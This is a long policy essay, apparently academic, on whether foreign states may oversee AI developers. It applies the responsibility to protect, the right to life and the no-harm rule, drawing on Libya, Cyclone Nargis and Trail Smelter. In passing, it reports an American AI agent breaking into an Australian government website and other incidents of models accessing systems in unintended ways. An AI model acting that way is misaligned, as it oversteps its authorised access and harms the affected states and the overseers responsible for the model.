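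Cunliffe (2010), in *Dangerous duties*, likens the change to abolishing the presumption of innocence. He also argues that it damages politics inside the state, because a government whose legitimacy depends on protecting people to a standard that foreigners enforce becomes responsible for its people rather than to them. E-International Relations' *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Liberal Dystopianism* argues that the doctrine judges a state by how effectively it protects people, not by whether it follows their political will. A competent dictatorship might therefore do well under it.

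Cunliffe's other main argument is that the responsibility to protect is what philosophers call an "imperfect" duty, one that belongs to no particular agent, so nobody can be called on to perform it. When a state fails its people, the responsibility passes to the international community as a whole, and powerful states choose when to act on it. They also face less suspicion about their motives than when they claimed a right to intervene, because claiming a duty lets them present themselves as acting for humanity.

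Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, tried to specify who bears the duty. She drew on the Genocide Convention and a 2007 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide in Bosnia. The court had considered Serbia's geographic and political closeness to the killers. Arbour reasoned that states with global reach should carry heavier duties in proportion to their power. Cunliffe replies that this gives the strongest states a licence to police the rest, and notes that the court's precedent involved one of Europe's weakest and most isolated countries.

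The paternalism objection rests on the assumption that citizens can hold their government to account if foreigners stay out. Deng began with people who could not do so because their own government was driving them from their homes. Cunliffe is right that outside supervision can weaken democratic control, but only where such control exists. Chandler's version of the objection would also apply to the European Court of Human Rights, where Europeans can take their own governments, yet it would be odd to say that Norway has stopped being sovereign or that its ministers now ignore Norwegian voters. Norway consented to that court, though, and the hard cases involve states that have not consented to oversight.

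Kratsios's argument at the Security Council resembles Cunliffe's. It is strongest against a foreigner who claims to be protecting Americans from American companies, but weak against an Australian official who asks, on Australians' behalf, how an American AI agent got into a government website. In the Australian case, only the point about proof still holds, that Australia should have to show something went wrong before Washington has to prove otherwise.

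### Whoever decides

Jeremy Moses approaches the doctrine as a realist, explaining international politics mainly by power. *Sovereignty as irresponsibility?* (Moses, 2012) separates two ideas of sovereignty that the literature tends to treat as one. In the first, sovereignty is a legal status that a state can lose by breaking its conditions. In the second, which Moses takes from Thomas Hobbes, the German jurist Carl Schmitt and the American scholar Hans Morgenthau, the sovereign is whoever has the power to make the final decision. On this view, if the Security Council can declare that a government has forfeited its protection, and can enforce that decision, the Council has become the sovereign there. If nobody can enforce it, the government remains sovereign however badly it behaves.

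Moses thinks the literature on R2P pays too little attention to power, especially in two of the commission's criteria for war. Right authority assumes a body that can decide for everyone, but Morgenthau thought the Security Council's permanent members were too divided for it to do so, except in theory over weaker states. Reasonable prospects of success rules out war against the great powers, as the commissioners themselves accepted. By 2024 Moses had concluded that the doctrine was beyond repair and that humanitarians should campaign to abolish war instead of looking for legitimate ways to wage it.

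Luke Glanville, an Australian historian of the doctrine, replies in his work on the antecedents of sovereignty as responsibility that rulers have had recognised duties for centuries, and that an unconditional right to be left alone is the more recent invention. This is a good answer to governments that describe the doctrine as a break with tradition. It doesn't refute Moses's point, because people can agree for centuries that rulers have duties without anyone being able to enforce them.

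Realists also tend to treat the power to decide as all or nothing, but in much external oversight it is partial. The US government has the final say over searches on American soil, but not over which models Kenya's ministries buy. Moses's argument is therefore much stronger against proposals at the top of the ladder than against those at the bottom.

### Libya, 2011

R2P had its most important test in Libya. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising against his rule, and the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions. On 17 March, with his troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupying force. Ten members voted for it, none voted against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Western aircraft attacked two days later and stopped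 the advance.

NATO soon took over the campaign, and its aims grew. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that operations must continue for as long as Gaddafi held power. The operations continued until rebels caught and killed him in October. Libya then slid into years of civil conflict.

Evans (2020), in *Libya 2011*, defends the original decision. He thinks the first strikes may have saved thousands of lives in Benghazi, though nobody can know the number. He condemns the United States, Britain and France for then turning a limited mandate into one for regime change without exploring alternatives or allowing serious debate. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, wanted to try for a ceasefire and a political transition, and Evans says it should have had the chance.

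Critics doubt that the two stages can be separated so neatly. The Hindu's *Smoke and mirrors* lists regime change among the reasons why such interventions have subverted international order instead of strengthening it. An interviewer in Oxford Research Group's *Aidan Hehir* recalled that Britain's House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee later questioned the humanitarian case itself. Evans's distinction is legally sound, but in practice, protecting a city from a government that intends to attack it again may require defeating that government, in which case the narrow mandate includes the wide one from the start. The commission's test of right intention helped little, because the interveners could sincerely say that removing Gaddafi protected civilians.

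Brazil tried to repair the doctrine. In November 2011 it circulated a paper at the UN on "responsibility while protecting", which proposed that states exhaust peaceful means and weigh the likely consequences before using force. Any force should stay within the letter and spirit of the mandate, cause as little violence as possible, and never do more harm than it was meant to prevent. The Security Council should also monitor how states carry out its resolutions and hold them to account. Western governments disliked the fixed sequence because it might delay a rescue. Brazil later softened that part and then let the initiative fade. The monitoring proposal should have been pursued for longer, because it directly addressed the Council's lack of any working means, after the vote, of controlling the states acting in its name.

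### Syria and Russia

Evans, who spoke to nearly all the participants in the Libya debate, believes the quarrel over the mandate was "unquestionably" the major factor in why the Council failed even to condemn Syria's government for attacking protesters in 2011. The votes partly support him. When Russia and China vetoed a draft on Syria that October, Brazil, India and South Africa abstained, and none of the three had much at stake there. But in February 2012 India and South Africa voted for a similar text, and Russia and China vetoed that one too.

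Russia had a naval base in Syria and sold weapons to its government. Russia and China had also vetoed draft Security Council resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, well before the bombing of Libya. The overreach in Libya probably lost the doctrine its sympathisers among the undecided states and gave its opponents a respectable reason to reject it, but it seems less likely to have changed Russia's vote on Syria.

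Russia itself has borrowed the doctrine's arguments. In 2008 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, appealed to the responsibility to protect after Russian troops entered Georgia. Russia had been handing out passports in Georgia's breakaway region of South Ossetia. In 2014 President Putin claimed a right to defend Russian speakers in Ukraine, using the doctrine's reasoning more than its name. In 2022 he accused Ukraine of genocide, one of the four crimes the doctrine covers, although the formal legal case for the invasion rested on self-defence. That March the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence to substantiate the accusation and ordered Russia to suspend its operations, but Russia did not comply.

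All three appeals fail the test in the 2005 text, since the Council authorised none of them. Defenders can fairly say that clear criteria helped other governments to reject the appeals, but the criteria did not stop Russia from using force. In each case Russia made the accusation, judged it and enforced its own judgment. The cases also show how easily a state can confuse, or pretend to confuse, protecting strangers with pursuing its own interests.

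### A norm that asks for little

Aidan Hehir, a political scientist at the University of Westminster, explains R2P's popularity with governments differently. In *Hollow Norms and the Responsibility to Protect*, he argues that they endorse it because it requires so little of them. They can praise it every year at the United Nations and still decide how to respond to each crisis based on their own interests.

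The Libya resolutions support Hehir to some extent. An online essay from Ethics & International Affairs (2012) notes that the Council explicitly invoked Libya's responsibility for its own citizens but left out the other half of the doctrine. The essay warns that this omission could rewrite the rules of sovereignty in favour of great powers. The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer had used the same omission to defend the intervention. Duck of Minerva's *R2P and the "Double-Standard Problem"* (2012) quotes his argument that Resolution 1973 nowhere mentioned an external responsibility to intervene, so the Council could not be inconsistent in ignoring one elsewhere. This answers the charge of double standards only by conceding Hehir's point.

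Evans cites the annual debates and scores of Council resolutions as evidence that governments accept the principle, and credits it with many successes in prevention. The best-known case is Kenya, where Annan led the mediation that ended the violence after the December 2007 election. Mares notes that no UN resolution formally invoked R2P there, although Annan and others at the UN described their work in R2P terms. Mediators had been settling disputes long before 2005, so it is hard to tell how much the doctrine added. Even supporters have conceded some points on coercion. Evans calls the record since 2011 "manifestly poor", and Bellamy wrote in 2023 that R2P was widely considered too controversial to use for activism or reform.

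The measures that survived this record are the ones that governments accept, such as mediation, monitoring and training. This is encouraging for proposals to share AI incident reports, which need little more than cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect that a new doctrine would open a laboratory to outside oversight when its government objects.

### When the states to be inspected are the United States and China

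Most of the criticism so far concerns powerful states overriding weak ones. Nuruzzaman (2013), in *The Responsibility to Protect Doctrine*, objects that the 2001 commission's exemption for great powers leaves them free to treat their citizens as they like. External oversight of frontier developers would reverse the roles of strong and weak states. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore were among the states that asked in September 2026 for an institution to verify what companies in much stronger countries are doing. Mamdani's history of guardians and wards therefore does not justify the United States in refusing their request.

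One older argument against intervention can also support oversight. Chandler, in *International Justice*, held that the advocates of intervention were attacking sovereign equality, the rule that all states have the same legal standing whatever their wealth, and not sovereignty as such. In his view, NATO's members would gain a right to intervene at will while Yugoslavia and Iraq lost their protection. Anyone persuaded by this should also worry about a world in which American AI agents can enter an Australian government system and Australia may not ask why. China has a better claim to the older complaint, since foreign powers forced unequal treaties and their own courts on it in the nineteenth century, but that history does not justify Beijing letting its developers harm smaller countries.

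The reversal is only partial, because the states that most need inspecting can most easily refuse. If the signatories of the September call founded their institution, its inspectors could visit developers in Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates but not in the United States or China, so small laboratories would open their records while the largest carried on as before. Each member would have consented, so nobody could call the institution colonial, but it would look much like the International Criminal Court that Mamdani described. The United States could also stay outside it while citing its findings against rivals, as it did with the court.

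A great power might also act without any institution, demanding safety checks in a weaker home state and threatening to cut off that state's supply of advanced chips. The old objection would then apply in full, even if the danger were real.

A further fear is that a state far ahead in AI could override everyone else's sovereignty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the claim that sole possession of AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way by every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt this, because the United States would have to reduce the harm it could expect from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, which depends on many difficult technical conditions. But rival governments might believe the claim anyway and start a war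 to prevent the United States from gaining that advantage.

Private ownership of the developers doesn't reassure rivals much. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. American promises would not be enough to reassure rivals either. A government that seems restrained today may behave differently once it has overwhelming power or new leaders, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

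This fear strengthens the argument from reciprocity, because a state can hardly demand respect for its own independence while it builds the means to end other people's. However, the critics who condemned preventive war in Iraq would rightly object to treating a capability as an attack. The fear also gives rivals a motive to misuse inspections. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory might care about safety and also want to slow the laboratory down or copy its work, and an American inspector in Shanghai might want the same. Washington could object, sincerely or not, that the mandate to protect civilians in Libya was used to overthrow its government.

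### What an AI case would have to show

A state that wants to oversee a foreign developer despite the objections of the developer's home government can answer the critics only by accepting limits on itself. The critics' arguments and the record suggest six such limits.

1. **The same threshold for every home state.** The states that want oversight should fix in advance which incidents or capabilities call for it, and apply the rule to friends. *Defining Down Sovereignty*, an essay on armed intervention, makes a similar demand, asking governments to spell out which failures count and which agency decides that one has occurred. Willingness to admit the same inspectors at home is a good sign of sincerity.
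2. **Evidence from the side that complains.** The burden of proof should rise with the severity of the measure. An affected state often has some evidence already, in the records of its own computers, and that may be enough to justify a question though not a search.
3. **A grievance of its own.** A state that speaks for its own people avoids most of the paternalism objection. One that claims to protect the home state's population has to explain why those people can't protect themselves.
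4. **A mandate that can't grow.** An inspection needs a written purpose and an end date, and the inspectors should report to whoever authorised them. Any harsher step needs a fresh decision. Brazil asked for much of this after Libya.
5. **A named body with a duty to act.** Otherwise the strongest members will choose their cases. The same body has to answer for the damage if its inspectors leak a company's secrets.
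6. **A judge other than the accuser.** Russia's appeals show what happens without one.

Australia could come close to meeting these tests if it only asked the United States to explain the June break-in. The agent entered an Australian government website, so Australia has a grievance and presumably some records, and it needs neither a mandate nor a judge to ask a question. It would have to be ready to ask Beijing the same question about a Chinese agent. If Australia wanted to send inspectors to OpenAI's offices, it would fail the last three tests, because no institution yet exists that could write the mandate, carry out the duty or judge the complaint.

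## Responsibility to the developer's own population

When Australia asks how an American agent got into one of its websites, it speaks for Australians. A foreign state could also claim to speak for the home state's own people. On that argument, a government that fails to protect its citizens from an AI deployment can no longer refuse outside oversight of the developer, just as a government that massacres its citizens can no longer call the massacre a domestic matter. Three cases test the argument: a state uses AI to commit mass atrocities; a state leaves a dangerous AI product unregulated, and people die; and a state accepts a small chance of catastrophe in return for large expected gains, but nobody has died.

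### A state that uses AI in mass atrocities

Suppose a government uses an AI model to search the phone records of an ethnic minority and pick out people to send to camps, where guards kill them. The killings are crimes against humanity and may be genocide, so the case reaches the threshold that UN members set in 2005. The government is attacking its own population, which is worse than failing to protect it. The same reasoning would apply if officials had used card indexes instead of AI.

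The technology affects which measures would help. Inspectors in the developer's offices would save few lives, whereas cutting off the model, or the computers that run it, might slow the killing. The state committing the atrocity may also be renting the model from a company abroad. The responsibility to protect then applies to that state and not to the developer's home state, which is not failing its own people. Other governments could still press the home state to end the service, since the 2005 World Summit text commits them to peaceful measures against these crimes.

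A model might also kill many people without orders from anyone. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that international law can hold a state responsible for failing to protect civilians from killers who are not its agents, a category they think would probably include AI. But genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and crimes against humanity require people who knowingly take part in an attack on civilians. The victims of a runaway model might well have a claim against their government, but under human rights law rather than R2P.

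### A state that leaves a dangerous product unregulated

Suppose instead that a company sells hospitals an AI agent that sets drug doses. The agent's mistakes kill thousands of patients, and the home state, which has no rules for such products, does not introduce any. The commission of 2001 would have counted this as grounds for intervention, because its first just cause covered large-scale loss of life through a state's neglect. The 2005 text does not mention neglect, so outsiders would have to show that the neglect was itself a crime against humanity. Governments disputed a similar argument in May 2008.

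#### Cyclone Nargis

On 3 May 2008, Cyclone Nargis hit the Irrawaddy delta in Myanmar (Burma) and killed about 140,000 people. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2016) traces the diplomatic quarrel that followed, using UN records and interviews with diplomats. The ruling generals, who were isolated, afraid of foreign influence and busy with a referendum, waited three days before asking for help. Even then they refused visas to foreign relief staff, seized two air deliveries from the World Food Programme and deported a Qatari search-and-rescue team.

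On 7 May Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, proposed that the Security Council invoke R2P, authorise the delivery of aid and impose it on the Burmese government. France's ambassador to the UN added that his country could send men, since its navy would soon be off the coast. Kouchner was accusing the generals of obstruction, but other governments mostly argued about whether the doctrine covered natural disasters. France's own president did not publicly support him. France eventually asked only for a briefing by the UN's head of relief and a Council statement calling for access, and it got just the briefing.

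China, Russia and South Africa refused because they thought the cyclone did not threaten international peace and was therefore a matter for Burma's neighbours. Vietnam also opposed the proposal, according to Business Recorder's *France sees UNSC 'cowardice'* (2008). Indonesia, which generally supported R2P, also wanted a regional response. The Chinese representative compared the generals' handling of the cyclone with France's handling of the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people there. The comparison left out the obstruction Kouchner was complaining about, but it identified a real difficulty, because most governments have at some time let people die through poor preparation.

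Some governments that wanted to force the aid through also avoided the R2P doctrine. Britain's ambassador said it did not apply to natural disasters, while the foreign secretary wanted every UN instrument to be available, including military force. American officials avoided R2P language so that nobody would accuse them of trying to overthrow the regime.

Gareth Evans (2008), in *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities*, warned that support for R2P in the Global South would "simply evaporate" if people came to think that it covered anything besides mass atrocities. But he also noted that crimes against humanity include inhumane acts "intentionally causing great suffering". Myanmar's generals were denying relief to hundreds of thousands of people in immediate danger of death, and he thought they had at least a case to answer.

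Cohen (2008), in *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect*, went further and argued that a natural disaster had become a man-made one. She thought the Council should have used the doctrine to organise political pressure, backed by the threat of stronger action but not necessarily by troops. She also recorded relief officials' objection that air drops without people on the ground would be inefficient and might cost lives. Others feared what Burma's army would do if ordered to resist.

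Foreign aid eventually entered Myanmar, with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as go-between. Thomas Matussek, then Germany's ambassador to the UN, told Junk that French rhetoric had delayed it by several weeks. A few scholars believe that Kouchner's threat frightened the generals into dealing with ASEAN. Neither view can be tested, but Junk found that most governments shared Matussek's. Kouchner later withdrew the call as inappropriate outside a conflict, according to E-International Relations' *Burma and the responsibility to protect*. In a 2010 debate in the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, the rapporteur reported that most states did not think R2P justified intervention after disasters, and that speakers had mentioned Myanmar as a model to avoid.

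The hospital case is weaker than the Burmese one and does not reach the 2005 threshold. The generals knew that people were dying and turned back supplies that would have saved them, whereas a government that has never regulated dosing software has not deliberately done anything comparable. If most states would not apply the doctrine to the generals, they will not apply it to a missing regulation. A state that invoked R2P anyway would probably repeat Kouchner's experience, with governments spending the crucial weeks debating what the doctrine means instead of dealing with the software.

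### A state that accepts a small chance of catastrophe

The American government comes fairly close to the last case. In his address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump promised not to "stifle growth" of AI, which he said many people expect to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", MeriTalk reported. But a president who does not believe in a danger has not knowingly accepted it, so the case has to assume a government that does believe in it.

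Officials might think that a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone in the United States, and proceed because they expect it to cure diseases. With about 340 million Americans, the expected loss is 340,000 lives, more than twice the death toll of Nargis. If the cures would save more people than that, proceeding would save lives on average. But a country can recover from 340,000 deaths, whereas if everyone died, no one would be left to rebuild the country or punish the officials who took the risk.

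Even so, the case does not meet the 2005 threshold. Accepting a risk is different from intending the harm, and the duty of prevention in the 2005 text covers only the four crimes. The 2001 commission allowed for "apprehended" loss of life, but it required clear evidence that the deaths were likely, and a one-in-a-thousand risk does not meet that standard. The doctrine therefore gives outsiders the least support where the possible harm is greatest.

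Lawyers and economists have also argued about such gambles outside R2P. John McGinnis, an American law professor, holds that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about whether it could destroy humanity, so regulation for that purpose should wait until regulators know more. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) respond in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whose criticism of precautionary regulation McGinnis relies on. Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and recommends a large margin of safety against them at the lowest possible cost. That seems the better policy for a danger nobody can measure, but Sunstein is advising a government on how to treat its own people, and applying his advice to anyone else would require a further argument.

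### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, make a legal argument that does not depend on atrocity crimes. They start from the precautionary principle, which governments stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle of international law and apply it to AI through the right to life.

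The argument then takes four steps.

1. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone against arbitrary loss of life, and customary law does the same for people in states that have not joined it.
2. A state must do more than refrain from killing. It must also protect people from threats that others create, including private companies, which have no human rights obligations of their own under international law.
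3. The threat need not be certain or imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, asks whether a threat is "reasonably foreseeable", and a state can break its duty even if nobody dies.
4. AI is a threat of this kind, so states must regulate it now. They need a legal framework for licensing, operating and supervising the activity, and they must investigate when someone violates the right.

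The second step is well established. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The third step is less secure than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders in which the Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated some of the islanders' rights, but not their right to life, partly because the government still had time to act. An American official could likewise argue that the government still has time to act on AI.

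The last step is the most contested, because the Committee has endorsed precaution for environmental damage and climate change, and the three authors extend it to AI by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since in both fields proof may come too late to be useful, but the authors concede that the principle's exact meaning is unsettled. They also want developers to have to prove that a model is safe before selling it, though they admit that reversing the burden of proof in this way does not yet have enough international support. Their argument makes it plausible that a state must assess the danger from frontier AI and have some binding rules about it. It does not establish how strict those rules must be, because states have some freedom in how they meet the obligation.

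#### A duty and a licence to enforce it

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a home state has a duty to its people to regulate developers. A further premise is needed to show that other states may step in when it fails to do so. Similarly, a father has a duty to feed his children, and neighbours who see him neglect it may call the authorities, but they may not take over his household.

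Druzin and colleagues leave this gap open and look to courts and treaty bodies, where citizens could sue their own governments, as climate campaigners have done. This route is limited in the countries that matter most. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but did not accept the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. It accepted a procedure for complaints by other states, but this can lead only to mediation and a report, not to an inspection. The Committee can also question American officials when it reviews the country's record.

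The responsibility to protect (R2P) contains the missing premise, that responsibility can pass from a state to the international community. But UN members limited that transfer to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and made it depend on a Security Council decision. Combining the transfer with the wide duty in human rights law joins two things that governments deliberately kept separate.

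### The self-government objection

Foreigners who claim to be protecting Americans must explain why the Americans' own choice should not stand. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument for respecting such choices in his book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and in a 1980 essay, "The Moral Standing of States". Walzer drew on John Stuart Mill, who thought that a people can become free only by its own efforts. Walzer argued that a political community has a right to work out its own institutions, and that foreigners know too little about its history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits it. They must therefore presume that it does, even if the government is undemocratic. Citizens may still be right to rebel against their government, even when foreigners have no right to attack it.

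Walzer illustrated this with an invented chemical that Sweden could put in Algeria's water supply to turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. Algerians might end up with more rights, but Walzer thought Sweden must not do it, because the Algerians would not have made the change themselves.

The argument suits AI risk well. How much danger to accept for how much benefit is an ordinary political question, and countries answer it differently for nuclear power, guns and speed limits. Experts can estimate the probabilities, but those estimates cannot determine the right trade-off. If a foreign body stopped a model that would have led to a cancer drug, Americans would bear the loss and could not vote the body out. Foreign judges may also be wrong about the danger, and it is hard to see why Americans should live with other people's mistakes instead of their own. Michael Kratsios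 made a version of this argument when he told the Security Council that Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf. He also said that his government's "primary responsibility" was to see that AI benefits its own citizens, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

The American argument, as Kratsios made it, relied on elections, so a Chinese official could hardly use it. The official could use Walzer's version, which does not depend on elections and protects any community as long as foreigners must presume that its government suits it.

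Walzer allows foreigners to stop presuming that a government fits its people when it massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of them. These acts are close to the crimes listed in 2005, so his objection protects the other two governments but not the one that uses AI in atrocities. He was writing mainly about invasion, though, and his presumption is a much weaker objection to a request for test results. It is weakest when a government gambles with everyone's lives. Self-government includes the right to make mistakes partly because a people can learn from them, which is impossible if the mistake kills everyone.

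### What Americans have agreed to

David Luban, one of the critics Walzer answered, objected that a government can fit a nation's culture without having the people's consent. A more specific doubt about AI is whether Americans know enough about the risks to have accepted them. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system of government reviews of frontier models before release. Three months later, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked him to publish the framework behind the reviews, which was still confidential. Voters cannot judge whether their government is checking models properly if they don't know what it checks.

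Americans' representatives have also had little part in the decisions. Before the June order, Hatheway argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that the country was relying on the discretion of a few executives, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models worked for the companies that sold them. She also noted a December 2025 executive order against state-level AI regulation. That order fits badly with the American case at the UN, because state legislators are elected representatives too. Sam Altman himself told the Security Council that a democratic approach to AI could not leave the biggest choices to "labs in San Francisco alone" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

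These points weaken the claim that the American people chose the present level of risk, but they do not show that anyone else may choose for them. Voters everywhere know little about most of what their governments do, and Americans have long accepted secrecy about weapons and intelligence. Children and future generations cannot consent to the risk, but they could not consent to an international inspectorate's rulings either.

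The best remedy for uninformed consent is information, and outsiders can supply some of it. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case that Druzin and colleagues cite, the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated people's rights by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to tell the public about them. A foreign institute that tests an American model and publishes the results gives Americans information they would not get from a secret review, and leaves the decision to them. It would need a much better argument to stop the model's release in the United States on their behalf. Outsiders would know even less about what the public wants in China, where the lack of a free vote makes it more tempting to claim to speak for citizens, and published test results might not reach them.

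### Whether a state that acts can be manifestly failing

The American government has not ignored the danger. On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios spoke at the UN, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each committed itself to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment
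- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted wording describes the July incidents fairly accurately. On 4 October Trump also announced a federal task force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

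The accord creates no legal duty, penalties or supervising agency, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will work out standards among themselves. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might later make sense.

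Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance. The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important, because the companies did not promise in the accord to publish the reports.

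A government can take action and still fail to protect its people. The Burmese generals eventually asked for help and delivered a little aid, but Evans still thought they might be committing a crime. The important questions are whether the measures address the danger and whether people are dying despite them. The American measures do address the danger, though weakly, and none of the 2026 incidents disclosed so far killed anyone. On those facts, the United States is far from "manifestly failing", even if one ignores the requirement of an atrocity crime.

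A government that relies on a voluntary accord may be breaching the duty that Druzin and colleagues describe. They ask for a legislative and administrative framework with licensing and supervision, and an accord is not legislation. The government can still have the right to write the rules itself, because the duty begins long before others may take it over.

The United States' right to refuse international oversight would be in serious doubt if a deployed model were killing Americans in large numbers and officials who knew this stopped engineers, courts or foreign experts from helping. Even then, most governments would probably hesitate to override its objection, as they hesitated in 2008 when Burma's military government obstructed foreign aid after Cyclone Nargis.

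## Responsibility to people in other countries

Under the no-harm rule, which is much older than the responsibility to protect, a state must not let anyone use its territory to cause significant harm to other states. If an American AI agent does damage in Australia from US territory, an Australian official can complain under this rule without showing that the US government has failed Americans. The rule requires due diligence, meaning a reasonable effort to prevent the harm, so a government that made such an effort and failed has not broken it.

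### A smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill

The rule grew out of a dispute over smoke from a private company's lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in the state of Washington. The farmers had little hope of suing in British Columbia because judges there would not hear claims about land abroad, so the United States took up their case. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let an arbitral tribunal settle the rest.

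In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 and put the smelter under trial controls. Its final decision, in 1941, held that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory injure another country, at least where the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada had to answer for the smelter although a private company owned and ran it. The arbitrators had found no earlier international ruling on air pollution and relied heavily on US Supreme Court judgments in disputes between American states.

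The tribunal then wrote the smelter's operating rules. It set hourly limits on sulphur emissions that changed with the season, the time of day and the weather, and required the company to use recording instruments and send monthly summaries to both governments. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call want something similar for frontier AI, with an outside body that sets standards for private companies and checks that they comply. But Canada had agreed beforehand to accept the tribunal's ruling, including any controls it imposed. Trail is therefore a good precedent for regulating a private company from outside when its home state agrees, but not when its home state refuses.

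The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, extended the idea beyond pollution in its first contested case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible anyway, because its authorities watched the strait so closely that they must have known about the minefield, and they had warned nobody. It ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

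The judges also accepted that a victim often cannot get direct proof of what happened on another state's territory, and may therefore rely more freely on inference. An affected state that has its own server records but not the developer's is in a similar position. But it may not enter the other state's territory to collect evidence. To find out what had caused the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. The judges feared that a right to intervene for such purposes would in practice belong to the most powerful states.

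In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and negotiate with Argentina. Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river they share without first notifying Argentina through their joint commission, as a 1975 treaty required. The Court did not find that the mill in operation had polluted the river unlawfully, and it rejected Argentina's argument that a precautionary approach shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay. It refused to order the mill's removal, so Argentina's remedy was the finding of a procedural breach.

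The judgment is more useful to an affected state where it explains what diligence requires. A government must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, against private operators as well as public ones. It must also ensure that someone assesses the effects of any industrial project that may do significant environmental harm across a border. A state can break these duties before any harm occurs, which matters for AI because nobody has yet seen its worst effects.

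The Court's most recent statement on the subject is its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, given in July 2025. The Court held that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, that the standard of diligence is stringent, and that a government can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. Because states owe this duty to one another collectively, a state that has suffered no damage can still demand that a breach stop, although it can't claim compensation for itself. If the same held for AI, Kenya could object to a dangerous American practice before it harmed any Kenyans. But the opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment.

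### Small chances of disaster

The UN's International Law Commission had already tried to turn the cases into general rules. In 2001 it completed 19 articles on preventing cross-border harm from lawful but hazardous activities. The General Assembly has commended them to governments, but they have never become a treaty. Some of the articles restate customary law, while others go further than most states have accepted.

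Under the articles, a risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. A factory that regularly leaks chemicals into a shared river poses the first kind of risk, and a nuclear power station poses the second. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. The Commission gave no figure for "low". It assessed risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. It expected more care as the danger grew, and the most care for ultrahazardous activities.

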